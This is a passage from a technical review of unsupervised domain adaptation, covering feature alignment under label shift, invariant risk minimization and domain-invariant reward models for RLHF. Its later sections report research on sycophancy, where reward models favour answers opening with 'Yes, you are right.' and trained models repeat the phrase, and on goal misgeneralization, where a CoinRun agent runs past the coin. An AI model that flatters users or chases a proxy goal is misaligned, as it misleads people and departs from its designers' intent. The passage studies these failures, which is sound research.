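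Their theory assumes that every class has the same number of images in each domain, so it doesn't cover label shift. But the counting floor applies only when a method forces the target's predictions to match the source's class proportions, and theirs doesn't.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, found that combining contrastive pretraining with self-training was 3 to 8% more accurate than either method alone across eight datasets. The combination did not produce this gain when there was no shift between domains.

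### What alignment adds to a pretrained model

*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods, including DANN and CDAN, on older and newer image networks of similar size, all pretrained on the same labelled dataset. On the transfer from photographs to clip art in DomainNet, source-only training reached 44.9% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 55.5% with Swin, a newer transformer network. The best published adaptation method reached 54.5% with ResNet-50, so changing the network raised accuracy as much as the best adaptation method did. The best method's relative gain over source-only training was 20% with ResNet-50 and 7% with Swin.

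Recent methods also lost their advantage over older ones on the newer networks. Removing three quarters of the unlabelled target data lowered accuracy by only about one point. Kalluri and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of this data. In the interval example, more target inputs would not have helped any method.

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, tested a much larger pretrained encoder, DINOv2-L, on labelling every pixel of street scenes. Their target was Cityscapes, a set of images from German cities. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100, and a model trained on all the target labels reaches about 85.

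| Labelled source data | Source-only | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Three synthetic datasets, one replaced | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adaptation helps less as the source data becomes more diverse, and it doesn't help when the source consists of three real datasets. It still protects against a poor choice of source data, since replacing one synthetic dataset with another lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points but the adapted model's by only 0.7. This adaptation method trains on predicted target labels and has no domain classifier, so the experiment measures how much unlabelled target data improves a pretrained model with this method. Adversarial alignment could help more or less.

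Newer alignment methods often use a pretrained model as a reference. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector to match the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder in both domains. This objective is compatible with any class mix, because each image only has to match its own frozen features. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) pulls features towards class prototypes from a DINO model. This improved street-scene labelling for every network and base method tested, though by less on stronger baselines.

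Some methods still align the two domains directly. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a domain classifier to contrastive pretraining, then freezes the encoder and fits a classifier on source labels. A transformer trained this way beat the same network without adaptation on five of six Office-Home transfers and four of six Office-31 transfers. The gains were largest when the representation was trained from scratch.

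Their theorem assumes that P(Z) and P(Y | Z) are the same in both domains. These assumptions imply that the class proportions are also the same, so the guarantee does not apply under label shift.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing CLIP's features to be domain-invariant could make the model forget much of what it learned from its varied training data. Its method instead encourages the encoders to represent the domain and makes only the final classification independent of it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026), plots of every model's features still showed which dataset the images came from, including for models that generalized well to outside data.

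Pretraining alone does not guarantee low target error either. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) starts from a medical-image encoder whose features are already stable across domains. Fine-tuning the whole network or only the decoder on source data did worse on every dataset than the paper's method, which keeps the features frozen. Fitting source labels does not constrain the network to preserve that stability.

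### Label shift in pretrained models

Neither Kalluri and colleagues nor Englert and colleagues varied the class proportions, so their results don't show whether label shift still reverses the gain from adaptation. The closest evidence comes from models like CLIP, which can classify images without labelled examples by matching each image to written class names. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) adapted such models to batches of unlabelled test images. Existing methods did well when the batches suited their assumptions, for example when every class was present. When only some classes appeared, or when similar images arrived together, the methods lowered accuracy below that of the unadapted model. These methods don't align two domains, but like those in RLSbench they can do worse than no adaptation when the class mix is unfavourable.

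Correcting the class mix, by contrast, doesn't require changing the encoder. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) keeps CLIP frozen, estimates the target's class proportions as images arrive, and reweights the predictions much as RLSbench does in its last step. The paper argues that CLIP's training data probably cover most targets, which would leave label shift as the main problem. Reweighting could then be enough if each class also looks similar in the training data and in the target, but broad coverage doesn't ensure this.

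*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts an estimated domain offset from CLIP's features, which is a mild form of alignment, then corrects for the model's bias toward some classes. This method had the highest average accuracy among those compared on ten cross-domain datasets.

With this order of steps, an offset computed as a plain average would depend on the class mix as well as on image style. If a score averages 1 for dogs and 0 for cats in both domains, and the share of dogs is 0.25 lower in the target, subtracting each domain's mean moves the target's dogs and cats 0.25 above the source's. The method instead estimates its offsets from a mixture of clusters, which limits the problem only if the clusters follow image style and not class.

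## Features whose link to the label reverses: choosing what to hold invariant

Correcting the class mix does not help when a feature's relation to the label changes between domains. Suppose half of everyone's mail is spam, and a filter can use two features: whether an email has an attachment and whether it asks for money. For the current users, 90% of spam has an attachment and 90% of legitimate mail does not, so the attachment feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The new user's colleagues send attachments, while the new user's spam contains web links instead, so for this user the feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Asking for money agrees with the label 80% of the time for everyone. Within each class, the two features are independent.

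Each feature is present in half of all emails in both domains, so an encoder that keeps either one alone aligns the domains perfectly. An encoder that keeps both does not, because the two features match (both present or both absent) in 74% of source emails and 26% of target emails. An aligned encoder can therefore keep only one, and minimising the label loss leads it to keep attachments, which give a source error of 10% against 20% for money. The resulting filter classifies 10% of the new user's mail correctly, whereas a filter using only the money feature would classify 80% correctly.

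In the square example, both candidate features fitted the source equally well. Here the objective favors the harmful one. Source-only training does no better, because the best source rule using both features also predicts from the attachment whenever the features disagree.

The unlabelled target mail is enough to show that one feature's relation to the label has reversed, because the figure drops from 74% to 26%. It doesn't show which feature reversed, since the figure would also be 26% if the money feature had reversed and the attachment feature had not.

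### Three kinds of invariance

Alignment equalises P(Z) across domains, and class-conditional alignment equalises P(Z | Y). A third option for training is *invariant prediction*, which equalises P(Y | Z), so that an email with given features is equally likely to be spam in both domains.

The attachment feature satisfies only alignment, while the money feature satisfies all three requirements. When the class proportions match, class-conditional alignment implies the other two, because P(Z | Y) and P(Y) together determine the joint distribution of features and labels.

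When the class proportions differ between domains, alignment and class-conditional alignment conflict. With two classes, as derived earlier, both can hold only if Z carries no information about the label. With three or more, Z can still carry limited information. Suppose the source has 40% cats, 40% dogs and 20% rabbits, and the target has 30%, 30% and 40%. A feature that is on for every cat, no dog and half of the rabbits is on for 50% of each domain. It satisfies both requirements and still separates cats from dogs, but only because the increase in the rabbits' share came equally from cats and dogs.

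Class-conditional alignment also conflicts with invariant prediction when class proportions differ between domains, for the same reason that label shift generally rules out covariate shift. Only features that determine the label with certainty can satisfy both. For example, if requests for money appear at fixed rates in spam and in legitimate mail, an email containing one might be spam 80% of the time when half of all mail is spam, but 57% of the time when a quarter is.

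Class-conditional alignment can also reject a feature when the rule for predicting the label from it hasn't changed. Suppose that in both domains, 80% of emails asking for money are spam, compared with 20% of other emails, but the share of emails asking for money rises from 50% in the source to 80% in the target. The share of spam that asks for money then rises from 80% to 94%, so class-conditional alignment would reject the feature.

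The right distribution to hold invariant depends on how the data arise. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) suggests that P(Y | X) often stays fixed across domains when the inputs cause the label, as when people annotate pictures. It is more likely to change when the label isn't created from the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. If the label causes the inputs through a mechanism that is the same in every domain, P(X | Y) stays fixed, which favours class-conditional alignment.

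### Learning from several labelled sources

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has terms for both kinds of feature in the email example. A *label-flipping feature* correlates with a class in opposite directions in the source and the target. The correlation for attachments, for example, is +0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target. A *conditionally invariant component*, such as the money feature, has a distribution within each class that is the same in every source domain and in the target.

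Data from one source domain isn't enough to distinguish the two, so Wu, Chen and colleagues assume that the designer has several, each with labels. They start from an existing method, the *conditional invariant penalty* (CIP), which minimises the average source error and penalises any difference in P(Z | Y) between source domains. If attachments agree with the label 90% of the time for one group of users and 70% for another, the penalty removes them. If they agree 90% of the time in every group, CIP keeps them and fails on the new user, as DANN does.

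CIP uses no target data, so it can't adjust to a change in the class mix. Suppose only 10% of the new user's mail is spam. An email asking for money is then spam only 31% of the time, so the best rule based on this feature lets every email through and has an error of 10%. CIP keeps flagging emails that ask for money and has an error of 20%. IW-CIP, an extension by Wu, Chen and colleagues, handles this case in three steps.

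1. Train a classifier with CIP.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled target inputs and estimate the class weights from its confusion matrix, as IWDAN does.
3. Train again with the same penalty, multiplying each source error by the weight of its class.

In the example, CIP flags 26% of the new user's mail, which implies weights of 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for legitimate mail. The weighted source error is 20% for the money rule and 10% for letting everything through, so the retrained classifier lets everything through, which is the better choice.

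Their theorem holds for any classifier and any estimated weights:

ε_T ≤ weighted source error + error in the weights + Ψ

Here Ψ measures how far the features are from class-conditional alignment. It is the largest difference between a source and the target in how often a classifier on those features assigns a given prediction to members of a given class. With current users as the only source and correct weights, the attachment rule has a source error of 10% and Ψ = 0.8, so its bound is 90%. The money rule has a source error of 20% and Ψ = 0, so its bound is 20%. Each bound equals the rule's actual target error.

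Like λ*, Ψ depends on target labels, but having several source domains makes it possible to bound Ψ under further assumptions. Wu, Chen and colleagues bound it for linear features, assuming that the label causes the inputs, the noise is Gaussian, and the domains differ only in shifts of each class's mean within a d-dimensional space. The differences among the sources then limit Ψ, provided that the target has shifted only in directions in which the sources also vary. To make that likely, the number of source domains has to grow at least in proportion to d.

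### Using an invariant feature to check alignment, and to guide it

A classifier k that uses only conditionally invariant components can also serve as a test for other methods. If the class proportions match, k has the same error in both domains. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that any other classifier h then satisfies

ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) + [ P_T(h ≠ k) − P_S(h ≠ k) ] − 2ε_S(k)

Every term on the right side of the bound can be measured without target labels. For the attachment rule, with the money rule as k, the lower bound is 0.10 + (0.74 − 0.26) − 0.40 = 18%, far below the true error of 90%. If the money feature agreed with the label 98% of the time, the lower bound would be 83%. In their experiments, the bound was also tighter when CIP was more accurate. It was too loose to be useful on synthetic data, where CIP was right about 80% of the time, and close to the true error on digits, where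 CIP was right more than 90% of the time.

A simpler bound is at least as tight. Wherever h and k disagree, one of them is wrong, so ε_T(h) ≥ P_T(h ≠ k) − ε_S(k). By this bound, the attachment rule's target error is at least 54%, which is enough to reject it. Wu, Chen and colleagues tighten their own bound by restricting it to target inputs on which CIP is confident. On the synthetic data, this showed that some aligned classifiers were wrong on more than half of those inputs.

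Their method JointDIP applies the same idea during training. It matches the joint distribution of the features Z and the invariant component between one source domain and the target. If the money feature is known to be invariant, the fall in matches from 74% to 26% can only come from attachments, so JointDIP rejects them. Unlike CIP, it can use a feature that varies among the other sources if the feature behaves similarly in the chosen source and the target.

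The guarantee assumes that the label causes the inputs, with the same noise in every domain, and that all classes are equally common in each domain. The encoder must be linear, and the joint distributions must match exactly. The invariant components must also be linear in the inputs and have a different average for each class. Under these conditions, JointDIP's features are conditionally invariant, and its target error is no higher than that of the best classifier on the invariant components. For nonlinear components, a stricter condition on their averages and higher moments still ensures class-conditional alignment.

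### What the tests show

The table gives target accuracy in three of Wu, Chen and colleagues' synthetic tests. In one, every feature shifts and no invariant component exists. In another, the share of positives falls from 50% in the sources to 10% in the target. In the third, six of 18 features reverse their relation to the label between the source that the single-source methods use and the target.

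| Method | Labelled sources | Target inputs used | No invariant component | Rare class in target | Reversing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | several | no | 54.4% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Alignment | one | yes | 87.6% | 62.0% | 34.5% |
| Alignment, pooled | several | yes | 86.4% | 60.1% | 82.0% |
| CIP | several | no | 55.9% | 75.7% | 81.8% |
| IW-CIP | several | yes | 54.0% | 90.4% | 81.2% |
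| JointDIP | several | yes | 86.8% | 70.6% | 85.4% |
| Trained on target labels | none | yes, labelled | 89.0% | 92.9% | 97.9% |

When a feature's link to the label reverses between domains, alignment to a single source does worse than guessing. Pooling the sources recovers almost all of the lost accuracy without any conditional matching, and JointDIP adds about three points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having more labelled domains, because a reversing feature doesn't reliably predict the label across them.

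IW-CIP scores 90.4% on the rare class, but always predicting the common class would score 90%. Its source accuracy in that test is 50.3%, so it more or less follows that rule, as the filter did in the email example. When no invariant component exists, CIP is barely better than guessing and plain alignment works well.

The results on images are mixed. In one test, models detected smiles in photographs of celebrities, where an open mouth correlated with smiling at +0.9 in the chosen source and −0.9 in the target. JointDIP scored 87.3%, alignment 82.0% and CIP 76.6%. When the correlations were +0.5 and −0.5, JointDIP and alignment both scored about 90%. On infographics, a target domain in DomainNet, pooled alignment scored 75.9% and JointDIP 66.0%.

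On tumour slides from an unseen hospital, pooled alignment reached 81.2% and JointDIP reached 82.7%, with less variation between runs. Both methods aligned to unlabelled patches that were mostly tumour-free, whereas the test patches were balanced. Aligning to the test patches instead, still without labels, raised the scores to 88.7% and 91.9%. The difference in class mix may explain part of this gain, but the two sets of patches also came from different slides.

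### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), is the best-known attempt at invariant prediction. It needs several labelled training domains and no target data. The goal is a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain at once:

min over g, h of Σ_e R_e(h∘g), subject to h ∈ argmin over h′ of R_e(h′∘g) for every e

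R_e is the average loss in training domain e. If attachments agree with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, the best predicted probability of spam differs between the domains. No single h then satisfies the constraint, so the encoder has to drop the feature.

Solving this exactly is hard because every constraint is itself an optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, has the encoder output the prediction directly and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1. It penalises the squared derivative of each domain's loss with respect to w. A non-zero derivative means rescaling the predictions would lower the loss in that domain, so the classifier isn't the best one there.

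Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time at best. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
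| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a model that can't see colour. Arjovsky and colleagues note that class-conditional alignment could also solve this task, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every domain. Class-conditional alignment would fail if the mix of digits changed.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two binary features and gives a case where the relaxation behind IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, fails. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other feature agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% in the test domain. Exact IRM uses only the stable feature and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the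 relaxation.

The relaxed version fails because it only tests whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss in either training domain. With labels coded as +1 and −1, its solution predicts 0.29 whenever the stable feature is on and the other is off. The average label in those cases is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other, so the exact constraint would reject this solution. It passes the relaxed test because the errors at different prediction values cancel out. The failure harms confidence rather than accuracy, since all three solutions follow the stable feature and misclassify 10% of the test domain.

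### How many training domains invariance requires

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when even the exact objective finds the right features. In their model, the label generates some features whose distribution within each class is the same in every domain, and d_e *environmental* features whose class means vary by domain. All the features are Gaussian. The input is a function of them, and each could in principle be recovered from it.

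If that function is linear and there are more than d_e training domains, the optimal IRM solution uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer domains, it also relies on environmental features. With 100 environmental features, IRM therefore needs at least 101 labelled domains to exclude them.

For example, suppose there are two environmental features and two training domains. The features average 1 and 2 for spam in one domain, and 2 and 1 in the other. The averages for legitimate mail are the negatives of these, and the noise has a variance of 1 throughout. The sum of the two features averages 3 for spam and −3 for legitimate mail in both domains, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. Keeping the sum lowers the training loss, so IRM keeps it. In a new domain where both features average −1 for spam, a classifier on the sum would be wrong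 about 92% of the mail. A third training domain would usually rule the sum out.

CIP would accept the sum too, because its distribution within each class is the same in both training domains. This limitation is why Wu, Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on having enough domains. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear representations also requires many domains, in general position. For d inputs and a representation of rank r, the number of domains must exceed d − r + d/r, which is 100 for d = 100 and r = 10. In their experiments, though, two domains were often enough. The coloured digits fit Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, since colour is a single environmental feature and there are two training domains.

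For nonlinear functions, adding training domains may not help unless they cover the possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that keeps only the invariant features near the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal encoder on at most about four training examples in a million, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost the same. On a domain far enough from all the training domains, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the environmental features reverse strongly enough there, its error exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. The theorem shows that the objective can't reliably exclude such an encoder, but doesn't show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between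 domains.

Requiring less invariance doesn't remove the need for many domains. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, train an autoencoder on unlabelled data from many domains and hold only some of its features invariant. They prove that this separates the stable hidden factors from the changing ones if the input is a polynomial function of the factors and the domains are diverse enough. In one of their settings, reaching 95% confidence with ten hidden factors would take about a thousand domains. Since the method uses no labels, it also cannot reject a feature like attachments, whose distribution stays the same while its relation to the label reverses.

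### A few labelled target examples

Labels from the target can show which rule to use when more source data can't. In the email example, the money rule would have about a 99% chance of scoring higher than the attachment rule on five labelled emails from the new user.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many labels this choice requires in linear regression. The designer has plenty of source data, n_Q labelled target examples, and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, but the designer doesn't know whether one symptom changes between patient groups, so the list contains the causes alone and the causes plus that symptom. The designer fits one predictor on the source data for each set.

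A candidate's *margin* is the difference in target loss between it and the best predictor on the list. The procedure matches the best candidate if every other candidate's margin is at least of order log(number of candidates) / n_Q, the source sample is large enough, and the inputs do not shift too much. If the best candidate is also the best possible target predictor, the number of target labels needed depends only on the number of features d. A learner without the list needs on the order of d/ε target labels to come within ε of the best loss.

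A matching lower bound shows that this can't be improved by much. Even with two candidates and unlimited source data, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the better one when the margin is below that order. Ignoring constants, 100 labelled target examples are enough to separate two predictors whose losses differ by about 0.01, whereas ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of about 0.1.

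In the linear causal models of Kostin and colleagues, large shifts produce large margins, so knowing what is invariant helps most when the domains differ greatly. They also explain that plain source training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks because the available domains usually don't identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict the target poorly.

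### When the prediction rule itself varies

The invariant rule is also not the best one for the new user. Flagging emails *without* attachments would be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the invariant rule, which uses the money feature. Requiring invariance protects against the worst case by ignoring a feature that is useful in every domain, though in different directions.

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to use such features by letting the prediction rule differ between domains. Their method learns one encoder for content, which predicts the label, and another for style, which identifies the domain. It then freezes both and trains a separate classifier on the content features of each source domain. For a new domain, it compares the distribution of styles in the unlabelled inputs with that of each source, and averages the classifiers of the most similar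 sources, giving closer ones more weight. If some current users also receive attachments from colleagues, and their mail otherwise resembles the new user's, their classifiers will get most of the weight.

The content encoder uses gradient reversal to remove information about which source domain an example came from, much as DANN does. But the lower bound on error under label shift assumes one shared classifier, and here each source has its own.

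Jiang and colleagues' central assumption is that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. They also assume several regularity conditions, including that a linear softmax classifier on the true content features is correct in each domain. Under these assumptions, they bound the expected excess loss on the target by the square of a sum. Some terms in the sum shrink with more data per domain. Another term, (K/E)^(1/d_M), reflects how far the target is from its K nearest sources among E, where d_M is the number of dimensions along which styles vary. With four such dimensions, halving this term requires 16 times as many source domains if K stays fixed.

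They also prove that when the rule varies, a single predictor can't remove all the error if it adds a linear function of the style features to a linear function of the content features. The lower bound on its error grows with the variance of the rule across domains, and more data can't reduce it. The style features can make spam more or less likely, but they can't turn an attachment from evidence for spam into evidence against it. A network that multiplies style by content could do so, and the lower bound doesn't apply to it. In tests on satellite images and on wildlife photographs grouped by camera location, reweighting the source classifiers raised both overall accuracy and accuracy averaged over groups.

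## Reward models trained to look the same across domains

Alignment has also spread to *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the winner the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores r determine how likely each answer is to win:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

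An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Human comparisons are scarce in some domains, such as questions in Korean or long essays. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use comparisons from a source domain together with unlabelled prompts and answers from the target. Their method, DIAL, attaches two small networks to the features of the language model Gemma-2b and trains them with two losses.

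- The *source loss* is the Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons. It trains a linear reward head.
- The *domain loss* is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between source and target features, which is the least average distance one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. A critic network learns to score source features higher than target features, and the language model learns to close the gap.

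The critic has the same role as DANN's domain classifier. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap, so the language model gets a useful signal even when the domains are easy to separate.

### Four transfers

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer. The first three rows show accuracy at picking the preferred answer, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

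| Source → target | Source-only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai, Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| 10 labelled examples → full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short argument fragments → full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first three transfers suit alignment well. The Korean, Thai and Chinese texts are machine translations of the same collection of English posts, the formal posts are rewrites, and the ten examples come from the target dataset. Good and bad answers should therefore be about equally common in both domains. The essays differ from the fragments in length, topic and quality, and on that transfer DIAL closed only a seventh of the gap to a model trained on target labels. A baseline that used no target data but also trained the model to generate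 the preferred source answers did about as well, at 0.562.

A fifth experiment shows how alignment can rule out a misleading feature. The model sees five foods, four from one category and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. When every source list contains four fruits, picking the item that is not a fruit works as well as picking the odd one out. When the main category changed from fruits in the source to snacks in the target, source-only training reached 9% accuracy, below the 20% expected from guessing, and DIAL reached 46%. DIAL probably did better because the odd item is one option in five in both domains, whereas "not a fruit" describes 20% of the options in the source and 95% in the target, so alignment penalises the "not a fruit" feature.

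Wu and Choudhury also describe how this could fail. Suppose the source lists have one vegetable among fruits and the target lists have one fruit among vegetables. A model could align the domains and still learn "not fruit", which is wrong on every target list. If the critic sees one right and one wrong option from each list, "not fruit" is true of half the options in both domains, so it is perfectly aligned, like the misleading coordinate of the square. If the critic sees all five options, the feature is true of 20% of source options and 80% of target options, and alignment would penalize it.

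### A bound that leaves out the best joint error

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a theorem. They measure error as the average probability that the reward model gives to the losing answer. If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the theorem gives

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½ K · W₁(source, target)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. The bound has no counterpart to λ*, so it seems to promise that alignment plus a small source error is enough.

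Matching a reward model's features across domains does not guarantee low target error. Suppose each answer is represented by one number, z. In every source pair the loser sits at z = 0 and the winner at z = 1, and in every target pair the positions are reversed. Half of the answers sit at each point in both domains, so W₁ is 0. With the score r = 5z, the source error is 0.7% and the theorem limits the target error to 0.7%, but the actual target error is 99.3%. The theorem applies to inputs, not learned features, but the bound still fails if z is the input and each target answer is shifted by 0.01, which makes the two domains' inputs distinct and raises the bound by only 2.5 percentage points.

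The gap in the proof is the step from pairs of answers to single answers. That step averages the error over the other answer in each pair and treats the result as the same function of a single answer in both domains. This discards which answer won, and the winner is what differs between the domains here.

### An error floor for scores

The error floor for classes has a counterpart for scores. The following argument is an inference from the counting proof, not a result in Wu and Choudhury's paper. Let f be the true reward, with average m_S in the source and m_T in the target. If the features are aligned, a shared reward head gives both domains the same average score, a. The average absolute error is at least |a − m_S| in the source and at least |a − m_T| in the target, so the two errors add up to at least |m_S − m_T|. For features that are only partly aligned, the average scores can differ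 by at most K · W₁, which gives

E_S|r − f| + E_T|r − f| ≥ |m_S − m_T| − K · W₁

where W₁ is now the distance between the two feature distributions and K is the steepness of the reward head.

Alignment gives both domains the same distribution of predicted scores. If the correct scores are distributed differently in the two domains, the source and target errors can't both be zero, even when the average correct scores match. For example, if every source answer deserves a 5, while half the target answers deserve a 3 and half a 7, the two errors add up to at least 2.

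Suppose three answers to a source prompt deserve scores of 5, 6 and 7, and three answers to a target prompt deserve 3, 4 and 5. A reward model with aligned features and no source error scores the target answers 5, 6 and 7. Each score is 2 points too high, so the source and target errors add up to 2, the difference between the average deserved scores.

| True score of target answer | Predicted score | Rank correct? | Passes a cut-off of 5.5? |
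|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | yes | no |
| 4 | 6 | yes | yes, wrongly |
| 5 | 7 | yes | yes, wrongly |

The ranking is preserved because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a constant offset doesn't change the loss. Such offsets don't affect any of Wu and Choudhury's measures either. Accuracy depends on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, and a correlation doesn't change when every score rises by 2. The floor could have been large in their experiments without affecting any number they report.

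Whether an answer passes a fixed cut-off does depend on the offset. Developers might use a cut-off to filter training data or to decide which answers a person should check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, treats thresholds and normalisation as part of the reward function and recommends tracking score distributions and rejection rates after deployment. With aligned features, this monitoring would miss the problem. In the example, the cut-off rejects one answer in three in both domains, although it should reject every target answer.

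Alignment also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. As with the swapped cats and dogs, an encoder can put the three target answers in the wrong order, scoring them 7, 6 and 5, without changing either loss.

### When the answers improve during training

The averages are most likely to differ during RLHF. The reward model learns from answers by an early version of the language model, and the language model then improves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the resulting change in answers as covariate shift. A reward model that can't match human judgement everywhere fits the early answers best, and training it on more comparisons of early answers doesn't make it fit the later ones.

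Wu and Choudhury used DIAL to counter this drift on prompts that the model should either answer or refuse, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each round of reinforcement learning, they aligned the reward model's features on the old comparisons with its features on the newest answers. The language model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

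The floor suggests a limit to this approach. Suppose half of the early answers and 80% of the current ones are right. A reward model that has fully aligned features and scores every early answer correctly must then score 30% of the current answers as wrong even though they are right. Wu and Choudhury gave the domain loss a weight of only 0.01 in their general settings, which may have kept the features far from full alignment.

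*HPSv3++* (2026), a reward model for image generators, avoids the conflict by making the scores depend on the domain. Its reward head takes the generator's capability level and the stage of reinforcement learning as extra inputs, and unlabelled images help calibrate it.

### Matching features within winners and losers

Other reward models use the same tools to remove a bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides answers into groups by a factor that shouldn't matter, such as length, and penalises differences in the model's outputs between groups. One version matches the groups overall, like plain alignment, and the other matches them separately among preferred and rejected answers, like class-conditional alignment.

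In their test of flattery, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained language models against each reward model and counted the test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with overall matching and 19.8% with conditional matching. The counting argument predicts this order. Answers with the phrase are winners 80% of the time and answers without it 20% of the time, so a classifier of winners with perfect overall matching has error rates that add up to at least 60% across the two groups. Conditional matching has no such floor. (The users' guesses in these prompts were correct, so the test measures how often the phrase appears and not whether the answers are true.)

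Conditional matching did not always perform best. In sentiment tests with a deliberately planted bias, it averaged about 83% accuracy on shoe reviews, against 62% for overall matching and 63% for the ordinary reward model. On film reviews it averaged 59%, against 88% for overall matching and 74% for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use gradient reversal differently in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They split the features into two parts, predict the reward from one, and use an adversary to remove information about the reward from the other. Because the adversary predicts the reward and not the domain, nothing forces two domains to have the same average score.

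Labels from a stronger model can also replace alignment. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted a model from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news by training it on news summaries written by a larger model. A judge model preferred the adapted model's summaries to human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 36% after training on the Reddit data alone. The adapted model's summaries were also less varied. The gain depends on information from the larger model about what makes a good news summary, which unlabelled articles don't contain.

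### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal misgeneralization* is a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A trained agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a stand-in for the goal its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. They then made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, so its goal was to move right, not to reach the wall.

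A little variety in the rewarded levels can greatly reduce the problem, as Langosco and colleagues found when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

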